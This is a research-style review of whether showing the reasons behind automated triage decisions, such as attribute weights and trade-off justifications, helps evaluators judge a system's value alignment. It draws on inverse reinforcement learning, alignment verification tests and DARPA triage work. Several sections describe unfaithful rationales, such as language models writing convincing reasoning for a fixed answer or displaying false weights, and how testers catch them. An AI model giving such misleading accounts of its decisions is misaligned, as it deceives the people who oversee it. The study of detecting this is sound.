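# Showing evaluators the reasons behind automated decisions: effects on judgements of value alignment

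## Decisions, rationales and judgements of value alignment

An automated system that chooses between people has to rank competing considerations, and anyone who might use it has reason to ask whether its ranking matches their own. Usually they see only its decision. One proposal in research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values) is to also show them how the system ranked the considerations and why it made its choice despite the loss involved. Reading these reasons may help people tell systems that share their values from systems that don't, or it may just make them think better of any system that gives reasons.

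### A triage case

A medic reaches two casualties at once. Casualty A has the graver injury, and casualty B belongs to the medic's own unit. The medic can treat only one of them first, and a piece of decision software picks A. A second medic now has to judge whether the software shares her values. She might see any of these displays (the wording and the weights are invented):

- The decision alone: "Treat A first."
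- The decision with attribute priorities: "Treat A first. Severity of injury: weight 0.8. Membership of the medic's unit: weight 0.2."
- The decision with priorities and a trade-off justification: the same lines, and then "Treating A first leaves B, a comrade, in pain for about ten minutes. That delay is worth accepting, because A would probably die within it and B would not."

The question of shared values arises where experienced people disagree. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), which announced the US defence research agency's In the Moment programme on triage, starts from the point that two seasoned military leaders may decide the same case differently. Because there is no agreed right answer in such cases, an evaluator cannot mark the software right or wrong and can only ask whose priorities it follows.

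The second medic is an *evaluator*, a person who judges a system's decisions, whether as a study participant, an expert or a future user. Everything on her screen beyond the decision "Treat A first" is *rationale*, the information shown with a decision to explain why the system made it.

An *attribute* is a consideration on which decision-makers differ. Each triage scenario in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) offers choices that count as high or low on one attribute, such as risk aversion. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define two attributes that are relevant to cases like this one. Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients according to their association with the decision-maker's unit, and merit focus is how far someone favours patients according to their moral responsibility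 for the situation. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a 2026 news item from the UK's defence laboratory, gives a simpler test of merit focus, which is whether a medic would treat the injured attacker or the victim first.

An *attribute priority* is the weight or rank that a system gives one attribute relative to the others. The weights on her screen help the evaluator work out where she would disagree with the software in other cases, which she couldn't learn from the choice alone. Suppose the software adds up weighted scores, with severity running from 0 to 1 and unit membership counting 1 for B and 0 for A. With weights of 0.8 for severity and 0.2 for unit membership, it picks A only if A's severity exceeds B's by more than 0.25, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If she thinks unit membership should count for nothing, she would disagree with the software whenever A's severity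 exceeds B's by less than that, even though they agree on this case. The *trade-off justification* adds the choice's harm (ten minutes of pain for B), its benefit (probably saving A's life) and why the benefit outweighs the harm.

Real displays can give less detail than this. *ALIGN* (2025) presents software that uses prompts to steer language models towards chosen attributes. In its demonstration, a model chooses which of two people to treat first, a thief or the less seriously injured person who tried to stop the thief. The unsteered model chooses the thief and cites the severity of the injuries. The model steered towards "moral desert" chooses the other person because that person has more "moral merit". An evaluator learns from that reason which consideration decided the choice, but not how much extra danger to the thief the model would accept, or why merit outweighed that danger.

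An evaluator can also agree with a choice but reject the reason for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *decision alignment*, where the system picks the option that the person's values favour, from *reason alignment*, where its stated reasons appeal to the values the person ranks highest. Suppose the second medic puts saving life first and so would treat A first. If the system recommends treating A first because a medic who favours comrades gets passed over for promotion, it matches her decision but gives a reason she would find contemptible. If it recommends treating B first because B's wound takes a minute to close and B can then help to save A, it appeals to her own value but reaches the opposite decision.

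Ordinary readers can see this difference. Park and colleagues wrote replies to everyday dilemmas, pairing each of two recommendations with each of two values. They kept only material for which human annotators, who did not know the intended labels, identified both the recommendation and the value correctly at least 85% of the time. However, they inferred each participant's favoured option from a values questionnaire rather than asking what the participant would actually do, so decision alignment in their sense can differ from plain agreement with the decision.

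### Explanation and justification

An *explanation* states what caused a choice, while a *justification* states the norm or value that makes the choice defensible. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of relevant social science, makes a similar distinction, in which a justification gives reasons to think a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. However, *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that AI researchers have not agreed on a definition of either word.

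Philosophers of action draw a sharper distinction between a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, and a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of John, who donates blood because he may have a contagious disease and knows that the blood service will test him for it. His wish to find out fully explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could run the test without putting anyone at risk. They also imagine a transparent rule for allocating organs that is fair except that it marks down any patient who drives a red sports car. The rule can be explained perfectly, but people who understand the explanation trust the rule less.

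Now suppose that the triage software picked A because A came first in its list of casualties. "A has the graver injury" is still a sound justification for treating A, but it is false as an explanation of the software's choice. A *faithful rationale* states the considerations that actually produced the decision. Because a rationale can read the same whether or not it is faithful, finding out requires testing the system itself.

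Babic and colleagues think people should seek justifications for automated decisions rather than explanations of how they were produced. They draw a comparison with an appeals judge, who asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover what really moved the trial judge. They argue that a patient placed low in a kidney queue has a claim to this kind of justification, and that a reliable system whose decisions people can justify deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

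This seems right for reviewing past decisions. It is much less convincing for judgements of value alignment, because the evaluator wants to know what the system will do next. An appeals court can uphold a sound ruling without asking whether the trial judge tends to favour the police, but whoever assigns judges to future cases should ask. Babic and colleagues are also sceptical of automating justifications, because they think moral reasoning is a job for people. A rationale that a system writes for its own decision is an attempt to automate justification.

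### Measures that studies often merge

A *judgement of value alignment* is an evaluator's view of how closely a system's priorities match her own values or some other stated standard. When the standard is her own values, survey researchers call this *perceived value alignment*. Until recently, each team wrote its own questions to measure it. Definitions of value alignment itself also varied. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and, in some papers, missing.

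Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) have since built and validated a 13-item questionnaire in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. Eight items concern whether the system seems to understand the user, such as whether it "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five are negatively worded and concern whether its actions reflect what the user wants, such as "The outcome mismatched what I had aimed for in this task."

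An *alignment score* is a number computed from a person's choices and a system's choices, regardless of what the person thinks of the system. In the simplest version, the score is 1 if the software made the same choice as the participant and 0 if it made the opposite choice. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) used this version for triage in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*.

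*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how studies measure people's use of AI advice, defines *trust* as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. Trust is related to perceived value alignment but distinct from it. A medic can be confident that a piece of software will do what it is built to do, and still think that it is built to do the wrong thing. Hegemann and colleagues found that trust correlated at 0.64 with their items on the system's actions and at 0.60 with their items on its understanding, so trust shares about 35 to 40% of its variance with each.

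*Agreement with the decision* concerns a single choice and reveals little on its own, because the person may have already held the same view or may accept whatever the machine recommends. Raees and Papangelis prefer a stricter notion, appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This definition doesn't apply directly to triage cases like those above, which have no correct answers, but it can be adapted by replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with "aligned" and "misaligned".

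*Delegation* means letting a system decide or act in one's place. Park and colleagues offered each participant three AI advisers, one of which matched the participant's values in both its decisions and its reasons. Participants answered "none of them" 12% of the time when asked which adviser they would consult on a new task, and 38% of the time when asked which they would let act on their behalf in the same tasks. So people may decline to delegate to a system even when it shares their values.

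Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that delegating to a significantly misaligned system can be the best option in a specific context, because rational delegation depends on the system's accuracy and reach (the acts available to it) as well as its values. A medic might reasonably hand the triage list to software that gives unit membership too much weight if it reads vital signs far better than she does.

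Studies often conflate alignment, trust and willingness to delegate. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as the willingness to delegate. Smith and colleagues used a "trust" rating that combined statements about the software's trustworthiness and its alignment with the participant's approach, so a higher rating could come from either. McVay and colleagues keep the alignment score, trust rating and delegation choice separate, which is much better. However, medics had to choose between two systems, so they could not indicate that they would delegate to neither.

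### What it means for a rationale to deepen or distort a judgement

Suppose evaluators use a 7-point scale to rate how well each of two systems matches their values. One system is aligned with those values and the other is misaligned, according to an independent standard such as an alignment score. The mean ratings below are invented.

| | Aligned system | Misaligned system | Gap | Average of both |
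|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Rationale, general shift | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Rationale, better discrimination | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Rationale, worse discrimination | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 5.35 |

*Discrimination* is how much higher evaluators rate aligned systems than misaligned ones. A rationale *deepens* their judgement if it increases discrimination and *distorts* it if it reduces discrimination. A *general shift* raises or lowers the ratings of all systems equally, so it doesn't change discrimination.

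The aligned system gains exactly half a point in all three cases, so a study that tested only aligned systems could not show whether the rationale had helped the evaluators, misled them or merely pleased them. Pooling the two systems is, if anything, worse, because the average does not change when the rationale is most helpful and rises most when it is most harmful.

A general shift in ratings can also do harm. If a commander delegated to any system that medics rated at 4.5 or above, showing the rationale would make the misaligned system qualify, even though the medics could tell the two systems apart exactly as well as before. Raising the threshold by half a point would fix this, but the commander would have to know that the shift had happened.

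Some evidence suggests that ratings of perceived value alignment respond to real differences between systems. Hegemann and colleagues showed people either a self-driving car that waited for oncoming traffic or one that made a risky turn. They also compared a travel assistant that planned a budget trip to London, England, with one that picked London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. On the items about the system's actions, the car that waited scored 0.81 standard deviations higher than the one that took the risk, and the assistant that planned the correct trip scored 0.96 higher than the one that didn't. These differences are large, but the failures were blatant, and choosing the wrong London looks more like incompetence than different priorities.

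The items about understanding separated the versions less well, by 0.24 and 0.45 standard deviations. The comparison did not include rationales, but this result matters for them because Hegemann and colleagues suggest that explanations might make people feel better understood without improving how they rate what the system does. If that happened for aligned and misaligned systems alike, the overall score would rise but discrimination between them would not change.

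## What decisions alone can show about a system's values

An evaluator can learn something about a system's priorities from its decisions, even without a rationale. How much she learns depends on which cases she sees, and a small model makes this precise.

### One weight and two pairs of casualties

Suppose the triage software grades every casualty from 0 to 1 on urgency and from 0 to 1 on affiliation (closeness to the medic's own unit). It then computes

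score = w × urgency + (1 − w) × affiliation

and picks the casualty with the higher score. The weight w, also between 0 and 1, is its attribute priority for urgency. All the numbers here are invented.

Casualty A has urgency 0.9 and affiliation 0.2, and casualty B has urgency 0.4 and affiliation 0.8. A scores 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w, and B scores 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.4w. So the software picks A whenever 1.1w > 0.6, or w is above about 0.545.

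Now take casualty C, with urgency 0.7 and affiliation 0.3, and casualty D, with 0.5 and 0.9. C scores 0.3 + 0.4w and D scores 0.9 − 0.4w, so the software picks C only if w is above 0.75. Two systems with different weights can therefore agree about A and B and disagree about C and D:

| | A | B | Choice | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.56 | A | 0.54 | 0.66 | D |
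| w = 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.44 | A | 0.66 | 0.54 | C |

A medic whose own weight is 0.9 would want to reject the system with w = 0.6, but she cannot tell the two systems apart by watching them both treat A. The choice of A shows only that w is between 0.545 and 1. If she initially thought every value of w equally likely, the chance that w exceeds 0.75 is now 0.25/0.455, or 55%, so her forecast for C and D is only slightly better than chance. If the screen correctly shows w = 0.6, she can work out that the system will pick D.

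The disclosure has to be fairly precise to be worth anything. "Urgency outranks affiliation" means only that w is above 0.5, and the choice of A already implied that it was above 0.545. In this model a bare ranking adds nothing to the decision. A trade-off justification could add a lot if it gave the exchange rate. At w = 0.6, D's lead of 0.6 in affiliation makes up for any urgency lead below 0.4, and C leads by only 0.2. At w = 0.9, the same affiliation lead makes up for less than 0.07. (Contrastive explanations, which set the chosen option against a rejected one, can carry this information.)

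The medic also needs to know the scale used to score urgency. If the designers rescaled urgency so that the worst injury scored 0.5 instead of 1, the software would need weights of 0.75 and 0.25, instead of 0.6 and 0.4, to behave exactly as before.

### What inverse reinforcement learning proves

Her problem is a simple case of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's *reward function* (the numerical score that it acts to maximise) from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. A policy π is optimal for the reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

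(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward in each state, P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ discounts later rewards. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state if the agent follows its policy. The condition means that the agent could never gain by taking action a once and then returning to its policy.

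An observer who knows the environment and the policy knows everything in that formula except R. Each action she sees implies a linear inequality on R, just as the choice of A implied 1.1w > 0.6. Usually many reward functions satisfy all of the inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule breaks ties but can be badly wrong about the agent. For the choice between A and B, it would pick w = 1, where A's advantage is largest, whichever of the two systems the medic was watching.

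Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every environment, because they differ only in their units and starting point. The ambiguity matters when reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment observed but different behaviour elsewhere. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. Square x may be the only rewarding square, or square y, which lies on some of those paths, may be rewarding too. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y is rewarding, and the experimenter also learns roughly how rewarding. In their simulations on 10 × 10 grids, where the largest reward was 10, the best estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5 on its worst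 square.

More data of the same kind would not have fixed this. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains unknown after infinitely many observations. If the agent always acts optimally, and takes every optimal action some of the time, the observer can narrow down the agent's reward function only to the set of functions that make the same actions optimal in that environment.

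An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its values than one that always picks the best option. If it chooses better options with a probability that depends on how much better they are, the frequency of its mistakes shows how close the options were. Suppose the triage software picked A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10d)), where d is A's lead in score. With w = 0.6 it would pick A about 65% of the time, and with w = 0.9 about 98%, so the medic could tell the two systems apart by running that one case many times. Skalse and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on the exact form of the randomness.

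They also show that the ambiguity doesn't matter when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A medic who will only face pairs like A and B doesn't need to know whether w is 0.6 or 0.9. Similarly, Herrmann and colleagues require near-perfect value alignment for delegation only when the agent will be trusted with whatever problem arises.

The trouble comes with new situations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that earlier work mostly tried to mimic behaviour in the environments it had observed, without aiming to generalise to new tasks. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different consequences in a new environment, many kinds of data leave the learned reward there essentially unconstrained. This is a worst case, because the proof needs reward functions that can depend on which outcome follows an action. Software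 that really did add up two weighted grades would not have that much freedom.

### Finding the weight without disclosure

The medic can estimate w much more precisely if she picks the cases herself. To test whether w exceeds some value t, she gives one casualty an urgency lead of 1 − t and the other an affiliation lead of t. The software picks the more urgent casualty exactly when w is above t. If she starts with t = 0.5 and halves the remaining range each time, seven pairs narrow w to a range less than 0.01 wide. If she tested only values of t below 0.5, even a thousand pairs would not distinguish w = 0.6 from w = 0.9.

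Amin and Singh's algorithm estimates a whole reward function from an agent's choices. It finds the agent's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states. Then, for every other state, it offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and it adjusts the odds by binary search until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. The method assumes that the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. The assumption is more realistic for hypothetical triage cases, because casualties are easy to invent.

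The medic may not need to know the robot's w. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) tried to design a "driver's test" that a robot passes only if its values match the tester's. They count a robot as exactly aligned when every policy that is optimal for its reward function is also optimal for the human's. They turn the human's reward function into a list of inequalities that the robot's weights must satisfy, then delete the redundant ones. For a medic with w = 0.9 who cares only about the two pairs above, the robot must satisfy w > 0.545 and w > 0.75. The second inequality implies the first, so she only needs to ask about C and D.

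These tests can be very short. In a small grid world with a goal, open ground and water, two questions about preferred paths were enough. In a simulated driving task, a six-question test classified robots perfectly when it was built from a synthetic human's preferences, but a pilot with real people's preferences reached only 72% accuracy.

Asking the robot to disclose its weights requires even less testing, since it takes a single query. A tester who can only watch actions can never verify exact alignment, because a robot that acts correctly in some state might act differently the next time it is in that state. But Brown and colleagues assume that the robot acts rationally on a weighted sum of features that it shares with the human, and their proofs assume that its answers are true.

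The shared features matter as much as the true answers. Suppose the software also gives weight to military rank, but the two casualties in every test pair have the same rank. No number of such pairs would reveal that it uses rank, but a full list of its attributes would. This is probably the best argument for disclosure in this simple model, since seven good questions are already enough to find w.

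### Showing people what the system values

When a robot infers a person's goals from what the person does, the person normally cannot see what it has inferred so far. In *transparent value alignment*, the robot discloses this as part of the teaching. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argued that people would teach a robot more efficiently if they could see the gaps in what it had learned. Sanneman's MIT doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), developed the idea into a general framework.

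A designer can show people all the weights in a robot's reward function, a subset of them, or a simplified version that merges several features into one. The designer can instead show the robot's behaviour, such as its best and worst routes, or what it does in states where a wrong move would have the worst consequences. Sanneman and Shah proposed four measures of how well people then understand the reward function.

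Two of the measures concern the weights. People either describe in their own words which features matter and which matter more, or pick features from a list and weight them. The score is the number of features and pairwise rankings that the person's answer shares with the robot's reward function, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the robot uses urgency and affiliation and ranks urgency higher. Someone who names urgency and age, with urgency higher, shares only urgency out of five items and scores 0.2.

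The other two ask about behaviour. People either pick the best of several courses of action by the robot's standards, and get the share of correct answers as their score, or demonstrate the best course themselves. For a demonstration the score is

1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*),

where R(ξ*) is the reward for the best possible course and R(ξ_H) the reward for the person's. If those are 10 and 8, the score is 0.8.

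The measures based on weights record only which of two features weighs more. Someone who knows that urgency outranks affiliation therefore gets a perfect score whether w is 0.6 or 0.9, but may still be wrong about C and D. The behavioural measures would detect this error only if the questions include a pair for which the two values of w lead to different choices.

Sanneman's thesis proposes four measures of the alignment between a person's reward function and an agent's, and validates them in an experiment with people. A factor analysis found two components, *feature alignment*, which is how similar the features and weights are, and *policy alignment*, which is how similar the resulting behaviour is. In the triage example, a medic with w = 0.9 and software with w = 0.6 have perfect policy alignment on A and B despite their different weights. Further experiments in the thesis suggest a trade-off,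 since more direct and complete information about the reward function also means more work for the user. Simplified versions of this information were a promising compromise when they suited the task.

Few researchers have put people in this position. In their review, McKinlay and colleagues describe two studies in which people explored a system's components or interacted with it to assess alignment, including Sanneman and Shah's factor analysis. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, have since proposed another measure of whether a reward function captures a person's preferences. Theirs is for the engineers who write reward functions.

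Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2024), in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, let a critic, either a person or a program, accept or reject the system's behaviour and its explanation separately. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which drivers always stop for people crossing with dogs. Four reward functions fit those recordings, one each for stopping for: pedestrians, pedestrians with dogs, pedestrians or dogs, and any object, including a plastic bag. The designers intend the car to stop for pedestrians or dogs, but it may learn to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, and then it might hit a dog that is out alone.

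The critic asks the car to explain its reward when the car meets a dog with a person. The explanation gives 0.5 of the credit to the combination, 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dog and 0.1 to the presence of an object. Stopping was right, so the critic can accept the behaviour, but the low figure for the dog is a reason to reject the explanation, even without footage of a dog alone in the road. The system then offers the explanation that another candidate reward function would give, and the critic ranks the two. The system discards every reward function whose explanations conflict with the critic's feedback, and repeats the process until an explanation passes every test.

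The method comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*. In five simple simulated tasks, the method predicted rewards in unfamiliar states better than methods that learn from behaviour alone. The researchers also showed that each ranking of two random explanations halves the remaining ambiguity, the same rate as in the medic's search for w, so seven rankings remove 99% of it.

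A single correct explanation from the critic is enough to recover the intended reward function, because an explanation here can give the function directly. One of the explanations Mahmud and colleagues use is the gradient of the reward, which is the list of weights when the reward is a weighted sum. The system computes this explanation from the reward function, so the explanation is guaranteed to be faithful to that function. The researchers plan to move on to natural-language explanations, which would be easier for people to follow but would lack this guarantee.

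### When a stated reason is evidence

Without the guarantee, the value of a stated reason depends on how often misaligned systems would give it too. Suppose the medic thinks it 50% likely that a system is aligned with her values, and its screen then shows "urgency first". If aligned systems show this 90% of the time and misaligned ones 20% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is aligned:

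(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%.

If misaligned systems also show it 90% of the time, her estimate is 0.45/0.90, which is still 50%. How much her estimate changes depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on how sensible the reason is. That ratio is 1 here and 4.5 in the other case.

The ratio is 1 whenever the rationale depends only on the decision. For example, a separate program might be given the two casualties and the choice, and write a plausible reason for it. If A was chosen, the program would write the same reason whether w was 0.6 or 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that nothing computed from a source of data can be less ambiguous about the reward function than the source itself.

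An evaluator who misjudges the ratio is worse off than one who ignores the rationale. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that a system is aligned, and assumes that aligned systems show "urgency first" 90% of the time and misaligned ones 20%. Her confidence rises to 82% when she sees "urgency first" and falls to 11% when she doesn't. If she is right about the rates, her confidence averages about 75% for aligned systems and 25% for misaligned ones, so the rationale helps her tell them apart. If both kinds of system in fact show "urgency first" 90% of the time, her confidence rises by an average of 25 points for both, and she feels just as well informed. Which case is closer to the truth for language models is an empirical question that depends on how faithful their rationales are.

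An evaluator is more likely to catch a false claim if she asks for claims that later decisions could contradict. Suppose software with w = 0.6 displays w = 0.9. Its choices will conflict with that claim for every pair that tests a value between 0.6 and 0.9. If the values tested are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is 30% of pairs, and the chance that there is no conflict in ten pairs is 0.7¹⁰, about 3%. The claim "Urgency first" would never conflict with the software's choices. This check assumes that the software decides in tests as it would in use.

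### Whether a sound justification is enough

Babic and colleagues think that automated decisions need justifying rather than explaining, and that the search for a complex system's real reasons is mostly hopeless. Their criticism of explanation tools also applies to displayed weights. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a simple linear model to a complex one around a single case and reports the simple model's coefficients. Because the fit is local, coefficients fitted to one loan applicant need not hold for the next. Similarly, a display of "w = 0.6" fitted around A and B might describe the software well there and still get C and D wrong.

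Their example of trust without understanding is paracetamol. Doctors have relied on it for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, because trials support it and regulators have approved it. A decision-maker can offer a false justification, but requiring one still puts a claim on record that others can challenge.

A sound justification can settle whether the medic should accept a past decision, but it isn't enough to establish the software's values. In the paracetamol comparison, doctors know what to expect from the next dose because researchers gave the drug to many patients and recorded what happened. To judge the triage software's values in the same way, evaluators would need a record of its choices over well-chosen cases, as in Brown and colleagues' driver's test.

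A system with no stable priorities can even pass if each of its decisions is justified separately. Suppose the software picks B over A and C over D. The first choice needs w below 0.545 and the second needs w above 0.75, so no weight fits both. Yet each choice has a respectable defence, loyalty to a comrade for B and urgency for C. Babic and colleagues notice a version of this problem in an imagined clinic that treats the sickest flu patients, finds that the result is racially unbalanced, and switches halfway to treating the poorest. They think the process may be objectionable even if the final totals look fair, and that the clinic should at least disclose the switch and the reason for it. They also concede that an appeals judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

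They would answer the medic that people ask about one another's motives to decide whom to trust in future, and that machines have no readily discernible motives and are "only useful or not useful". But she does not need the software to have motives. The weight w is only a number that determines what the software will do with C and D, and she can estimate it from the software's choices or check it against them.

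## Tests of whether a stated rationale matches what drove the decision

How far the medic can rely on a displayed rationale depends partly on how the system produced it. The rationale can come directly from the calculation that made the choice, for example when software adds up weighted scores and then prints the weights. A language model can write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it chooses, so the reasoning may influence the choice. A model can also write a rationale for a decision that is already fixed. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) produced this last kind on purpose, by giving models the correct answer to a problem and asking for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" that leads to it. Such reasoning may be valid at every step even though it did not produce the answer.

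Real systems mix these routes, so one part of a display can be faithful while another part is not.

### Kitware's scoring method

Kitware is a US software company that builds decision-makers for DARPA's triage programme. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, its triage software uses a language model only to rate the options, and an arithmetic distance function makes the choice. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, set out the method, which they tested on everyday moral questions and on ratings of chatbot replies:

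1. A user sets a target profile, which is a number from 0 to 1 for each attribute.
2. For each attribute, the program gives a language model the scenario, all the options, a definition of the attribute and five solved examples that resemble the scenario.
3. The model writes a short reasoning statement and then scores every option from 0 to 1 on that attribute.
4. The program can repeat step 3 five times and average the scores.
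5. The program works out how far each option's scores lie from the target profile and picks the nearest option.

Suppose the two attributes are merit focus and affiliation focus, and the target profile is (0.2, 0.8). The model scores option 1 at (0.3, 0.9) and option 2 at (0.7, 0.4). (These numbers are invented.) The distances are

option 1: √((0.3 − 0.2)² + (0.9 − 0.8)²) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14

option 2: √((0.7 − 0.2)² + (0.4 − 0.8)²) = √0.41 ≈ 0.64

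so the program picks option 1. If the screen shows the target, the scores and the distances, this part of the rationale is faithful by construction, because the program has no other way of choosing. The medic can even work out what would have changed the decision. With a target of (0.6, 0.5), option 1 would be 0.5 away and option 2 only 0.14, so the program would have picked option 2.

The scores could still be wrong. Suppose option 1 hardly favours the medic's comrade, and its affiliation score should have been 0.1 instead of 0.9. Option 1's distance would then be 0.71, and the program should have picked option 2, but the screen would look just as orderly with the wrong score.

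The reasoning statements give the model's reasons for its scores. Scoring doesn't use the target profile, so the program can score the options once and reuse the scores for any target. (With six attributes and seven levels each, Adams and colleagues count 117,649 possible targets.) This is a strength, since the model can't adjust its scores to suit the decision for a particular target. But it also means that the same statements would accompany opposite decisions. A statement may also leave out something that affected the score, such as the order of the options. If the program averages five scores, no single statement accounts for the result.

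An evaluator could also mistake the target, which gives the level of each attribute the user wants, for a set of priorities. A third option at (0.2, 1.0) would be 0.2 from the target, so the program would still prefer option 1. Someone who read 0.2 and 0.8 as weights would calculate 0.78 for option 1 and 0.84 for option 3, and would predict the wrong choice. The plain distance function counts a miss on either attribute equally, although Adams and colleagues note that other functions could weight the attributes.

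Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes algorithms for the programme's second phase that also predict how relevant each attribute is to the case. This brings the system closer to having priorities it could display, but someone also has to check the relevance predictions.

### Prompted choices and DecisionFlow

In *ALIGN*, also from Kitware, the language model makes the choice itself, and an output template forces it to write its reasoning before naming an option. Whether the attribute in the prompt drives the choice varies a lot between models. With Qwen2.5-32B, prompts about risk aversion raised the share of choices that matched the prompt from 50% to 87.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share stayed at 50%. A screen that read "Priority: risk aversion" would therefore be roughly true of Qwen2.5-32B but false of Llama-3.1-8B.

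*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* describes an earlier version of this approach that adds a vote. The program samples five responses to a prompt for the target (say, high fairness) and five to a prompt for its opposite. Responses to the first prompt count as votes for the options they choose, and responses to the second count as votes against. The program then shows the reasoning from a randomly selected response that chose the winning option.

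Suppose three of the high-fairness responses choose A and two choose B, while four of the low-fairness responses choose A and one chooses B. If each high-fairness vote adds one point and each low-fairness vote subtracts one, A scores 3 − 4 = −1 and B scores 2 − 1 = 1, so B wins. The evaluator sees one response's argument for B, but not that most of the high-fairness responses chose A or that A lost because of the low-fairness votes against it.

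The vote did improve accuracy, which for Mistral-7B rose from 73% to 80.5% on high targets and from 64% to 85% on low ones. A change that brings decisions closer to the target can therefore also weaken the link between a decision and the reason shown for it. The paper acknowledges that explanations written by language models have "clear caveats", but still proposes showing them to users so they can judge how much trust is appropriate.

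In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) aimed to derive decisions and rationales from the same calculation. A language model first lists the options, the relevant attributes and the facts about each. It then weights the attributes, and the method drops any whose weight falls below a cutoff (0.3 in the triage tests). Next, the model turns the remaining information into a formula for each option's total value. Finally, it picks the option with the highest total and writes a rationale that names the most influential attributes and any constraints that ruled options out, and contrasts the choice with the runner-up.

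The rationale comes after the decision, but there is a written calculation to compare it with, which is much better than having none. However, the calculation doesn't always determine the decision. In one error that Chen and colleagues list, from a case about two crash victims, the model calculated 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 1.26 for the first strategy and 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.7) = 1.17 for the second, then labelled the second one optimal. Ordinary code that picks the larger total, like the last step of Kitware's method, would have prevented this error.

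Using code would not correct the weights. When three annotators checked 80 cases step by step, the step that assigns weights and filters attributes had the lowest accuracy. Unlike Kitware's scorer, the model is also given the target when it sets the weights, so it could choose weights that suit an answer it already favours. DecisionFlow raised GPT-4o's accuracy on triage cases from 67% with an ordinary chain of thought to 79%, but this measures whether the choices fit the target, not whether the rationales are faithful.

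### Adding a cue

When a model writes its own reasons, researchers usually test them by asking the same question with and without a cue that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. For triage software, a tester could swap the two casualties' units and leave their injuries the same. If the decision switches from A to B and the new rationale mentions only B's bleeding, it has omitted the unit swap that changed the decision.

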